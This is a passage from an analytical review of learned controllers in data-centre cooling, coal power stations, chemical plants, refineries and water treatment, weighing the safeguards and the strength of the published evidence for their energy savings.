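But the percentages don't cover the chillers, pumps and cooling towers outside the room. Zhan and colleagues describe the result as a 14–21% saving in the data centre's cooling system, and note that cooling typically takes 30–40% of a data centre's energy. The cooling units in these two rooms used only about 4% and 6% as much energy as the servers. At a typical site, the saving would be 1–3% of all cooling energy. That is smaller than the 9% and 13% savings in the Trane trials, which covered whole chiller plants.

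Average power was about 4 kW lower in Room A and 6 kW lower in Room B during the tests with all units than on 6 May. Over a year, that would save about 92 MWh across the two rooms, worth about 9,000 euros at 100 euros per MWh. An owner would weigh this saving against the cost of overheating servers that run a large website, which helps explain why the trials began slowly, with four units.

Some of the energy use may also have shifted from the fans to the chilled-water system. The learned controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, so it used more chilled water for the same cooling. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the water entering the units when the controller took over a whole room, but they did not report the chillers' power. If the pumps serve many rooms, the extra demand from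 one room would also be hard to detect.

### The trouble with consecutive periods

When a trial compares one period with the next, the new controller's measured saving includes the effects of everything else that changed. Suppose the cooling units' energy use falls by 0.5% of its starting level each day because the weather is getting cooler. If PID control runs for 14 days and an equally good new controller runs for the next 14, the new one will appear to save about 7%. If the two alternated daily, the false saving would be only 0.5%.

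This problem affects server rooms less than offices or shopping centres, because most of their heat comes from the servers. The May figures are also hard to explain by chance. The figures for the two PID days differed by about 2% in Room A and hardly at all in Room B, while those for the next three days, under learned control, were 14–18% lower. These short tests on neighbouring days are the best evidence that the controller saved energy.

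The savings of 20% and 21% come from a weaker comparison, between the tests with all units in October and November and a single 7.5-hour PID window on 6 May. Server load in Room A was about 5% higher in November than in that window. If the fans had run at the same speed on both dates, the ratio would have fallen by more than 4% without any saving. The units' actual power fell by 17% in both rooms. The ratio can also understate the saving. In September, when Room B's load was lower than in May, its cooling power fell by 20% but the ratio fell by only 16%.

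The team compared the hours just before and after the controller took over all units. The ratio dropped in both rooms while server load and water temperature stayed steady. This supports a real saving, though the team plots the change without giving a percentage.

In the longest comparison, in Room B, the learned controller ran four units from 17 June to 1 July, and PID ran the same four from 2 to 16 July. Zhan and colleagues grouped the results by the hour and by server load. The learned controller had the lower ratio at every load, and its advantage grew as load rose, while the PID ratio stayed almost constant. Both kept the cold aisles below 25 °C. Hot-aisle temperatures clustered around 29 and 31.5 °C under PID and around 30 °C under the learned controller.

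Each controller ran for two weeks, which gives 336 hours each, many more than the windows in May provided. But the trial switched controllers only once, so a hot spell in July, a cleaned filter or a rearranged rack would have affected only one side of the comparison, and more hours on each side would not have revealed it. Alternating the controllers every day or two would have spread such effects more evenly between them in the same four weeks.

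In May and September the learned controller ran in both rooms on the same dates, so neither room could serve as a check on the other. If one room had stayed under PID control while the other switched, a change in the PID room's ratio would have shown how much of the change in the other room was due to something they shared, such as colder water from the chillers.

The choice of comparison periods also leaves some doubt. The team selected periods with similar server loads, which is sensible but lets the controller's developers influence the baseline. For a detailed 48-hour comparison, they set 29 June to 1 July under the learned controller against 13 to 15 May under PID, although PID took over the same units on 2 July. The May days may have matched the load better, but they also included a short spell in which PID changed the fans and valves abruptly, which the team presents as a difference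 between the controllers.

In total, the learned controller ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024. The team observed no temperature violation, though that is weak evidence against rare failures. The table of savings covers about 410 of those hours, counting each room separately, and the two-week run covers another 336.

Four of the authors worked for Global Data Solutions, the company that supported the live experiments and paid for part of the research. Zhan and colleagues are also using the project's web page to recruit for a startup that will build industrial control systems. Neither fact makes the measurements wrong, but nobody outside the project has repeated them. *人工智能驱动的算力基础设施能效优化技术现状及展望* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese review of AI for energy efficiency in computing facilities. It stresses three steps for putting such controllers into service: checks in simulation,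 a staged launch and a controlled comparison. The server-room project had an exemplary staged launch, but it used no simulator and its comparison was only partly controlled.

### Rival methods on 22 servers

In the live rooms, the team compared the learned controller only with PID. The owner did not tolerate temperature violations, and the team judged that other learning methods might not be safe enough to try on servers with real users. It therefore built a small testbed with 22 servers and one air-cooling unit, where overheating would not disrupt any business.

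Each method ran the unit for six hours at each of three server loads, between 4.9 and 8 kW. The team set the cold-aisle limit at 22 °C, stricter than in the live rooms, to make the task harder. Besides PID and the new controller, they tested model predictive control, implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning, a safety-centred offline method called FISOR and an older cooling algorithm called CCA.

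Zhan and colleagues report that conservative Q-learning and CCA used less energy than the new controller but let the cold aisle get too warm. The new controller never exceeded the temperature limit. They also report that it was the most efficient at every load, presumably among the methods that stayed within the limit.

Conservative Q-learning's failure shows that its name can mislead. The method discourages actions that are not in the recorded data, but it accounts for temperature only through the reward, so a policy can stay close to familiar actions and still combine them in a way that makes an aisle too warm. The method had performed well in Qin and colleagues' simulated tasks, but if the owner had allowed it into the live rooms on that evidence, the servers might have overheated.

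CCA was at a disadvantage because its designers meant it to learn by trial and error in a simulator, and the team gave it a fixed set of records instead. Its result is evidence against using such a method offline, but it is weak evidence of how CCA performs as designed.

Learning was also easier on the testbed than in the live rooms, because its 61 days of records came from deliberately varied loads and settings, and the controller chose one temperature setpoint instead of 22 fan speeds and valve positions. Testbed trials can therefore help screen out weak methods, but a method that works there might still fail in a live room.

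The team also tested variants of its controller on the testbed. Without the time-reversal term, the controller saved less energy at both low and high load. Multiplying the temperature penalty by 5 or 10 made little difference. At low load, the cooling unit used 29.7% as much energy as the servers with the original penalty, 29.4% with five times the penalty and 31.0% with ten times. None of these versions broke the limit. These results are reassuring for an owner who can't say exactly how bad a violation would be, although each version ran for only six hours at each load.

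### DeepThermal and the coal furnace

The older project's baseline consisted largely of human decisions. A coal-fired generating unit grinds coal to powder, blows it into a furnace with air through 20 to 48 openings, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Too little air leaves carbon unburnt, while too much carries heat up the chimney. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that most modern units reach a combustion efficiency of 90–94% and that most plants still depend heavily on their operators' experience. It estimates that an extra 0.5% in a 600 MW unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

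DeepThermal learned from one or two years of records at each station. The team left out older records because equipment wears and changes. They reduced more than 800 sensors to between 100 and 170 measurements, and about 100 control variables to between 30 and 50 actions. With a record every 20 to 30 seconds, each unit had one to two million records.

The team then trained a neural network to simulate the plant. The network has one block for grinding coal, one for burning it and one for making steam. Each block passes information to the next, so a change in the coal mills affects the furnace and then the steam. On recorded data, the simulator's typical error was about 60% lower than that of a standard network of the same type, but this does not show how well it predicts the effects of actions the operators never took.

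Because the policy is trained partly in this simulator, it could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. DeepThermal uses two filters to reduce this risk. To find unreliable predictions, the first adds small random disturbances to a simulated situation and action and measures how much the prediction varies. If a tiny change in a valve position moved the predicted efficiency from 93.5% to 95%, the filter would discard that sample.

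The second filter looks for unfamiliar combinations of situation and action. Another network estimates how common each combination is in the records, as a score *p*. If the score falls below a threshold *l<sub>p</sub>*, the predicted reward *r* shrinks to

$$\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l_p-p)}$$

With κ = 5, the value the team used in benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward and a shortfall of 1 cuts it to a sixth. The policy can still choose an unfamiliar action, but only if the simulator predicts a large enough benefit.

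The order of the two filters matters because a simulator can correctly predict the result of an action nobody has tried, if the pattern is simple. DeepThermal therefore keeps unfamiliar samples that pass the first filter but reduces their reward. In tests on a simulated running robot, looser thresholds worked better when the records were varied, and stricter ones worked better when the records were narrow. Power stations probably need stricter thresholds, since Zhan, Xu and colleagues say the records contain operators' stereotyped habits.

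Safety enters as a cost that combines breaches of the limits on electrical load, furnace pressure and temperature, with weights chosen by experts. The policy must keep the expected total cost below a limit *l*. Training enforces this with a price λ on the estimated cost *Q<sub>c</sub>*:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[Q_c] - l)\big)$$

If the estimated cost is 12 and the limit is 10, the penalty weight rises at every step until it is large enough to make the policy reduce the cost. When the cost is below the limit, the weight falls. This method limits only the average cost over time, a constraint that Bloor and colleagues consider too weak for most process plants. Because the costs are added together, better temperature control can also offset worse control of furnace pressure.

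### Operators kept their hands on the controls

DeepThermal worked in advisory mode, so operators changed the settings themselves. A screen in the control room showed the current value of each control variable with the recommended value below it. A red value meant a large gap between the two, and a yellow one meant a moderate gap. The designers copied the layout of each station's existing control screens so that operators could find the matching controls quickly.

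The system was installed at the Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu power stations. Zhan, Xu and colleagues report tests at all four and say that industry experts accepted the projects, but they give efficiency figures for only two.

| Station | Electrical load | Largest gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52 points |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31 points |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48 points |
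| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51 points |

The Langfang tests took place in July 2020 and lasted between 63 minutes and just over two hours. In the test at 200 MW, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%, while the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C and nitrogen oxides from 128 to 119 milligrams per cubic metre. At 300 MW, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%.

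These changes are physically consistent, because hot exhaust and unburnt carbon are two of the main ways a furnace loses energy. But they are not fully independent evidence, because plants usually calculate efficiency from these same measurements, so one faulty reading could affect several of the results.

The table gives the largest gain over the starting value, which overstates the typical gain. If the true efficiency never changed but readings scattered around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 60 independent readings taken over an hour would on average be about 0.23 points above the true value. Readings a minute apart are correlated, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for a good part of the 0.31 points at Nanning. An average over the second half of each test would have been more informative.

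Each test also compared the operators with themselves an hour earlier, before anyone had asked them to concentrate on combustion. An experienced operator who spends an hour adjusting air valves may well raise efficiency without any software. To separate the effect of the software from that of the extra attention, the team could have asked operators to do their best in some hours with the recommendations on the screen and in others without them. The published tests also omit how often operators followed the advice. Any gain can therefore only be credited to the software and the operators together, and it doesn't show how the policy would have performed with direct control of the furnace.

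The six tests lasted less than nine hours in total. Saving thousands of tons of coal a year requires operators to follow recommendations for dozens of settings on every shift. Google's operators had found that kind of work too demanding with their own advisory system. The tests are not accompanied by annual fuel figures for the four stations, although an owner would most want to know fuel consumption.

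*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists DeepThermal as a real-world deployment and repeats the three largest gains from Nanning. It calls the improvement in combustion efficiency significant, but the evidence is still three tests of about an hour.

### Closed-loop control in later power stations

Neither of Zhan's groups appears to have published newer field results from these systems. For data-centre cooling in general, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

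Other Chinese power stations have since moved from advising operators to closed-loop control, mostly with different methods. *Research and Application of Intelligent Combustion Optimization Control Technology* (Liu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-loop control of boiler combustion. The team, which includes engineers from the Caojing power company in Shanghai, combined physical models, experiments and machine learning to search for the best settings.

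A coal-fired heat and power plant in Tianjin uses a system that measures the temperature throughout the furnace and adjusts combustion within three seconds. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's notice nominating the project for a science prize, *关于拟提名2025年度天津市科学技术奖项目的公示* (2025), says the system raised boiler efficiency by more than 0.5% and saved 2.74 grams of coal per kWh. If the plant burns about 300 grams per kWh, that is a saving of 0.9%, so either the efficiency gain was well above 0.5% or something else also helped. The university took part in the project, and the notice does not describe how the saving was measured.

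The most detailed account, in *Critical Review of Intelligent Coal-Fired Power Technologies and Applications* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025), is of a 600 MW unit at Dingzhou. Steam temperature there responds slowly to changes in load, and operators used to correct it by hand many times a day. The new system forecasts the temperature with a neural network trained on plant records and adjusts the setpoint in advance. A form of model predictive control then regulates the spray of cooling water into the steam.

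After the system had been in use for some time, operators made over 98% fewer manual adjustments to steam temperature per day. The temperature stayed within 5 °C of its target during load changes, compared with 8 °C early in the project. A second system decides when to start and stop the coal mills, a task that accounts for more than 30% of daily manual operations in a conventional unit. After three months, it had reduced manual operations on the mills by more than 96%. In one case, it replaced an upper mill with a lower one, and the main steam temperature rose from 535 to 543 °C, which improves efficiency.

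The Dingzhou results are also before-and-after comparisons by people who worked on the project. The drop in manual operations is good evidence that the operators trusted the system enough to leave it running, which DeepThermal's hour-long tests could not show. It is weaker evidence of fuel savings, and the review gives no overall figure for those. The learned part of the steam system makes forecasts and a conventional optimiser chooses the actions, so Dingzhou does not test whether a policy learned from operators' records can safely run a furnace. Liu, Du and colleagues list reinforcement learning as a direction for future research in coal-fired power.

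## Operating records from data centres, chemical plants and gas plants

A few learned controllers have stayed in service for years, far longer than any of the field trials. Outsiders know about them mostly from announcements by plant owners and software vendors. These announcements cover real production through summers, winters and maintenance shutdowns, but rarely include the measurements needed to check whether the controller did no worse than the operators.

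### Google's data centres

Google's first results date from 2016, when its software only gave advice. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) reported a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in overall energy use after two years of tests. The 15% probably refers to overhead, which is the energy used by cooling and everything else except the computers. If it referred to the total, cooling would have taken 37.5% of all the energy in the data centres, which is far too high for Google. For 2025, Google reports that overhead added only 9% to the energy its computers used.

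Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). They ran a separate model predictive controller in Google's data centres and documented its 17.9% cost reduction much more thoroughly. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 40% figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may not indicate much about an operator's own site.

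Direct control began because operators found the advice too laborious to carry out. Gamble and Gao report that the operators asked whether similar savings were possible without the manual work. The later system produces a new set of commands every five minutes, or 288 sets a day, which nobody could enter by hand for long.

Under direct control, the improvement over each site's historical performance rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Google measured performance in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. A plant that had used 0.50 kW per ton would use 0.44 after a 12% improvement and 0.35 after a 30% improvement.

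Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same months. But the seasons changed too, and cooling takes less electricity in cold weather. One operator said the software learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, a saving available for only part of the year. Google has not said whether it adjusted the comparison for weather. The published curve shows a trailing twelve-month figure, which would smooth out the seasons, but direct control had been running for less than a year, so the early points must cover fewer than twelve months or include months under the advisory system.

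It is also unclear whether the baseline was set before or after the advisory system was introduced. If it was set after that system had cut cooling energy by 40%, a further 30% cut would leave cooling at 42% of its original energy use. If it was set before, direct control initially saved 12%, well below the 40% Google had claimed for advice alone. The gap could be due to differences between sites, since Google has not named any of them.

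### Google's eight safeguards

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, which act at different points between the choice of a command and its effect on the plant.

In the first step, uncertainty estimation, the software estimates its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discards those with low confidence. In the earlier chiller example, this could have removed the 16 °C setpoint that looked best only because nobody had tried it. The step works only if the software has low confidence in its wrong predictions, and Google has not published how it calculates confidence or where it sets the cut-off.

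In two-layer verification, the cloud software then compares the chosen command with limits that the operators defined, and the local control system compares it with its own limits before carrying it out. The second check could catch a command that a fault had corrupted on the way, or one that satisfied an outdated list in the cloud. A command that broke a limit missing from both lists would pass both checks. Neither check can guarantee that the system will meet a state constraint, such as a maximum temperature.

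A controller in the cloud also depends on a data link. If the link fails unnoticed, the plant may hold its last setpoints while the weather and the load change. Google keeps the cloud software and the plant in constant communication, presumably so that either side can detect a break, but it has not said how long a break must last to trigger a handover.

Two more safeguards deal with the plant's response. Continuous monitoring checks whether the AI system violates the safety constraints. If it does, automatic failover moves the plant to a "neutral state", which Google has not defined. Like the fallback in the Trane trials, failover acts only after a violation has begun.

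Smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during a failover. Suppose the learned controller is running the cooling-tower fans at 40% speed and the old rules call for 90%. An instant jump would disturb the water temperature and stress the motors. A gradual change avoids this, but it delays full cooling when the plant is already too warm.

The site's existing rules remain available as a backup, and operators can override any AI action. Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range later.

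It has not published how often any of these safeguards acted. An average saving of 30% could be consistent with weekly failovers or with none, and an owner considering unattended control would need to know roughly how often they happened.

### What Google has disclosed since 2018

The paper on the Trane trials is the most detailed later source on the algorithm. Luo and colleagues describe the core of their controller as similar to the one in Google's data centres. They say their buildings were harder to control because the software ran several chillers at once, which meant many more possible actions and limits, and because the demand for cooling varied with the number of people in the building. Demand in a Google data centre is fairly stable. These differences may partly explain why the Trane trials found savings of 9% and 13% rather than 30%, though the stricter comparison could also explain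 much of the gap.

Gamble and Gao described a controller in which neural networks predict the results of possible actions and a search finds the best one. They did not call it reinforcement learning, and their description would also fit model predictive control with a learned model. Luo and colleagues do call their own version reinforcement learning. Their networks estimate the energy use that follows an action when the current policy makes the later decisions, which is a form of value estimate. The search then improves on that policy, and each night's retraining evaluates the improved policy using the newest data. Alternating evaluation and improvement is policy iteration, a standard form of reinforcement learning.

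By that definition, Google's controller also uses reinforcement learning, if its training was similar too. It is a short-sighted kind, however, because Luo and colleagues' networks cover only the next 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues used a fixed period partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than discounted rewards.

Google's current efficiency figures do not show how much the controller contributes. The 9% overhead for 2025 is an average over all its data centres and also reflects building design, climate and power equipment. Suppose cooling accounts for six of those nine points and the controller saves 30% of cooling energy. Without the controller, cooling would take 8.6 points and total overhead would be 11.6%. A better building design could easily reduce overhead by the same 2.6 points.

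### A distillation column at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, trained its best-known learned controller in a simulator instead of on plant records. The controller runs part of a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

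Butadiene's boiling point is close to those of the substances mixed with it, so the distillation column needs steady conditions to separate them. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Rain or snow could quickly upset the balance. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, part of Yokogawa-sponsored coverage, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. Staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried and failed to automate the valves with the existing control system and with advanced process control, which includes model predictive control.

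The controller was therefore compared with manual control of an unusually awkward task. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told the 2026 conference covered by Control Global that the company "did not want to replace PID or APC where they already work well". Starting with a manually controlled task was sensible, but success there is weak evidence that the controller would match a well-tuned automatic system elsewhere.

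### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Its two main papers, from 2018 and 2020, test it on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues.

Dynamic policy programming improves a policy in small steps. In its basic form, each new version is

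$$\pi_{new}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{old}(a \mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

where *Q* is the estimated value of action *a* in situation *s*, and η controls the size of the step. Suppose the old policy opens or closes a valve with equal probability, and opening it is worth 2 units more. With η = 0.5, the new policy opens the valve 73% of the time. With η = 0.1, it does so only 55% of the time. Small steps keep one bad estimate from changing the whole policy at once.

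The kernel is a function that scores how similar two situations are. The algorithm uses it to estimate values in a new situation from similar ones it has already tried, so it needs fewer trials.

"Factorial" means that the policy chooses a move for each valve separately, based on the same sensor readings. With ten valves and five possible moves for each, there are almost 10 million combinations but only 50 individual moves. With two valves, as at Yokkaichi, the number falls only from 25 to 10. Choosing separately can miss moves that help only in combination.

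FKDPP's small steps keep each new policy close to the previous one, while the similar behaviour penalties in offline learning keep the policy close to what operators did. After many steps, FKDPP's policy can therefore end up far from operators' habits. Staff at Yokkaichi report that FKDPP sometimes moves the valves in ways "humans would never think of".

Operators' practice at Yokkaichi was therefore the standard for comparison and the fallback, but the controller was trained in a simulator. Training in a simulator avoids the problem of narrow records, because a simulator can show the result of any action, but it exposes the controller to the simulator's errors. If the simulated column responds twice as strongly to waste heat as the real one, the controller will learn to move the valve too little, and further training in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake.

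Published accounts differ on how much the team used the plant's records to build the simulator. Yokogawa (2022) states that the team built it from the plant's design information, while Control Global reports that the team used actual plant data. Both could be true, since engineers often build a model from design drawings and then adjust it to match measurements. If so, records of past operation influenced the controller indirectly, through the simulated physics.

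### From the simulator to the valves

The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy for industrial safety. After training the controller, the team checked it against past operating data, including how it would have acted when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and assessed whether the plant would have stayed stable, whether the product would have met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global reports that the team went back to training whenever the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear.

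For the next six months, operators reviewed the recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, they could have made about 17,500 decisions. This tested the policy on the real column while a person could still reject a bad setting. Neither company has published the share of recommendations that operators rejected, which would be very informative.

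The controller then took direct control from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that it ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, and that all the product met its specification. Rule-based limits restricted its commands. The plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active, and the team had planned what to do if the AI system malfunctioned.

No operator took over during the 35 days, but some had wanted to. In Yokogawa's case study, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was doing things with the valves that they hadn't thought of. They evidently left it on, so the unbroken 840-hour run reflects the decisions made on those calls as well as the quality of the controller. If operators had felt free to switch it off without asking, the run might have been shorter.

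Staff described the fallback as a return to normal operation of the control system. That means a person again adjusts these two valves every 15 minutes, so the fallback works only if someone on the shift still knows how to do it.

### The 40% steam saving and four years of service

The controller resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year in total before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it. In their joint announcement of 30 March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials report that it ran stably while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control.

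According to a footnote, the 40% reduction is measured only against the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. If the column used 10 tonnes of steam an hour, 2 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut would save 0.8 tonnes an hour, or 8% of the column's steam. Neither company has published the actual quantities, and later accounts, including Yokogawa's own case study, give the 40% without the footnote.

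The companies also haven't said which months of manual operation they used for the comparison, or how they allowed for changes in production and raw materials. Some of the saving is probably real, because the reported effect is large and operators who fear losing control of the level have good reason to use extra steam as a safety margin. Outsiders can't tell how much of the saving would remain after correcting for production.

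There is also no published figure for how close the operators kept the liquid level to its target. Staff at the plant say the controller keeps the level within 5%, and they would like to reach 2%.

Two accounts appear to conflict on whether the control model coped with changes to the plant without being revised. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use even after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But according to Yokogawa's case study, a new and more stable version went into service in April 2022, after the scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Unless the two accounts refer to different shutdowns, the team had revised the model at about the time it was reported to have stayed the same.

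In the most recent account, from 2026, Sakura reports that the controller had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems related to the model. He also described the AI as "never the only safety barrier". Long service is better evidence than the steam figure in one respect, because ENEOS Materials could have switched the controller off at any time and would have borne any losses from its mistakes. The company evidently finds it at least acceptable compared with manual work. But an owner might also keep a controller that saves no steam, because it spares operators a tedious job.

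Yokogawa has since moved the method into its main product, the CENTUM control system. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that CENTUM would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that FKDPP models can now run in the same field controllers as PID loops. They would then not depend on a remote link, as Google's design does. The launch shows that Yokogawa expects demand but adds no new evidence on performance.

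### Several controllers in one gas plant

Natural gas often comes out of the ground with hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which form acids in water. A gas plant removes them by bringing the gas into contact with an amine solution, which absorbs them. Steam then heats the solution to drive the acid gases off, and pumps return it for reuse. Circulating more amine gives a wider margin on gas purity but takes more steam and pumping power, so a cautious operator will tend to circulate more than necessary.

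Yokogawa has installed FKDPP in such a unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* describes the unit as one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive parts of a gas plant. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running the unit. The team trained them in a simulator, assessed their reliability and connected them to the plant's existing control and safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the unit, until they controlled its core process.

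In the initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%, the process became more stable, and operators intervened manually far less often. These figures come from Yokogawa, although the announcement also quotes an Aramco executive on the value of the project. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and neither company appears to have published its outcome since.

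The three savings are not independent, because using less amine reduces both the steam needed to regenerate it and the power needed to pump it. A change in the incoming gas could also produce them. If the gas's acid gas content falls from 10% to 9%, there is 10% less to remove, and the plant needs roughly 10% less amine under any competent control. The useful measure would be steam per tonne of acid gas removed at the same purity of treated gas. Yokogawa has published neither that figure nor the length of the comparison.

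Several controllers can interfere with one another, a problem the single column did not have. If one reduces the flow of amine while another reduces the steam, each change may be safe alone, but together they could leave too much acid gas in the product. Yokogawa calls its controllers coordinated but does not explain how. The three phases would at least have let the team look for such conflicts as each section came under control.

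### Refineries

ENEOS's Kawasaki site has the clearest owner's account of any refinery. ENEOS developed its system with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, separately from Yokogawa's work at Yokkaichi. Preferred Networks (2023) describes the first unit, which extracts butadiene. The companies announced a two-day trial of autonomous operation in December 2021, repeated their tests and started continuous operation in January 2023.

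The second unit, an atmospheric distillation unit, is much more central to a refinery's operation. It splits crude oil into the streams that become petrol, diesel and other products. ENEOS (2024) reports that the AI system has run it continuously since January 2024.

| Kawasaki unit | Continuous AI operation since | Sensors | Key factors under control | Valves adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene extraction | January 2023 | 363 | 13 | 9 |
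| Crude distillation | January 2024 | 930 | 24 | 13 |

Switching from one crude oil to another upsets the temperatures and flows throughout a distillation unit and is one of the harder jobs for its operators. ENEOS published plots in which the system holds a key value near its target through such a switch. The plots are useful evidence that the system can handle this task, but ENEOS chose the examples and didn't show operators handling comparable ones.

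ENEOS reports that both units ran more stably and efficiently than under manual operation, but gives no percentages. Manual operation may also be a weak baseline for a refinery, since many refineries have long used model predictive control. An owner who already has a good predictive controller would want a comparison with that.

The companies also do not disclose how the system learns. They refer to sensors "for prediction", which suggests a model that forecasts the plant's behaviour, but it could have learned from operators' records, a simulator or both. Kawasaki therefore shows that a neural or other learned system can keep controlling a crude unit, but not which of the methods for avoiding distribution shift made that possible.

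ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as in regular operation. In 2024 the company planned to extend the system to its other refineries and later sell it. In February 2026 it still presented the crude unit at Kawasaki as its landmark achievement (ENEOS, 2026).

Announcements from other plants are less clear about whether operators or software control the process. SK Innovation has started to apply AI to seven processes at its Ulsan complex in South Korea and aims for gains of about 100 billion won a year by 2030, according to *60년 달린 울산CLX, AI 두뇌 달고 다시 뛴다* (이, 2026). The Chinese control-system maker SUPCON (中控技术, 2026) says its AI model is moving Jingbo Petrochemical towards autonomous operation. Neither announcement is evidence of closed-loop control by a learned policy.

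### Why published successes look better than typical results

Companies tend to announce the projects that went well, which biases the published record even when every figure in it is accurate. Suppose 20 plants install controllers that save nothing, and unrelated changes in weather, raw materials and equipment shift each plant's energy use up or down with a standard deviation of 8%. The three best plants will show an average saving of about 12%, and if only those three publish their results, readers will see three successes.

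Selection of this kind could explain much of a result like Fadhili's 10–15%. It could not plausibly produce a 40% cut by itself unless the quantity measured varies much more than total energy use. The steam used to hold one column's level may well vary that much, because it is a small part of the plant's consumption and depends on the weather. A count of all the sites where a vendor had installed its controller, including those that later removed it, would be better evidence than another success story.

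Claims to be first are also less certain than they look. Sakura described the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, which began in January 2022, as the first reported case of AI directly controlling a chemical plant's outputs, but ENEOS and Preferred Networks had announced their two-day autonomous trial a month earlier. Yokogawa based its claim on its own survey. Its later claim, to the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, relied on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. Such a search misses any controller whose owner has not disclosed it, whether because it works well or because it failed.

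## Learned control of water and wastewater plants

Operators make many of the routine choices in drinking-water and wastewater plants, and several utilities now leave some of these decisions to learned controllers. A mistake usually takes longer to show than in a cooling plant, and it can put a town's drinking water or a river at risk.

In a drinking-water plant, operators add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together so that filters can catch it. They also decide how much chlorine to add, which pumps to run and when to backwash the filters by pushing clean water through them in reverse. In a wastewater plant, operators decide how much air to blow into the tanks where bacteria break down the ammonium in sewage. This aeration uses more energy than any other process in the plant, commonly about half of its electricity. Too little air can leave more ammonium in the outflow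 than the discharge permit allows, and too much wastes power.

### Late results and rare storms

Operators usually choose a coagulant dose by jar test. They take samples of the incoming water, add a different dose to each and pick the dose that leaves the water clearest. *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) reports that operators tend to add more than the test indicates, as a buffer against sudden changes in the water. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that operators need more than 30 minutes to respond to such a change by laboratory test.

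The effect of a new dose is also delayed. At a small pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, Liu raised the dose from zero to its maximum and measured the organic matter in the filtered water. The reading began to change after about 30 minutes and levelled off after about three hours. The controller in the Trane trials predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so if it were used here, its predictions would end before the effect began. Excess coagulant can also clog the filters, which takes days or longer to notice.

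The water entering a treatment plant changes with the weather. *GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a year at Drayton Valley. Clean water flows under the river ice in winter, melting snow brings dirt in spring, and heavy rain causes further surges in early summer. A fire in town can suddenly raise demand, and readings shift whenever someone cleans a sensor. Retraining once a day was enough for the cooling plants, but Janjua and colleagues argue that river water changes so much within a day that software should learn continuously. In their tests, which used recorded data and did not involve controlling a plant, a predictor that kept learning was more accurate than one trained only on old records.

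Health rules and discharge permits set constraints on the plant's state, which software can't guarantee just by checking its commands. Some regulated quantities also lack a sensor. Many cities regulate free chlorine, the chlorine still available to disinfect the water, but the Drayton Valley pilot had no sensor for it.

### A controller that learned to stop dosing

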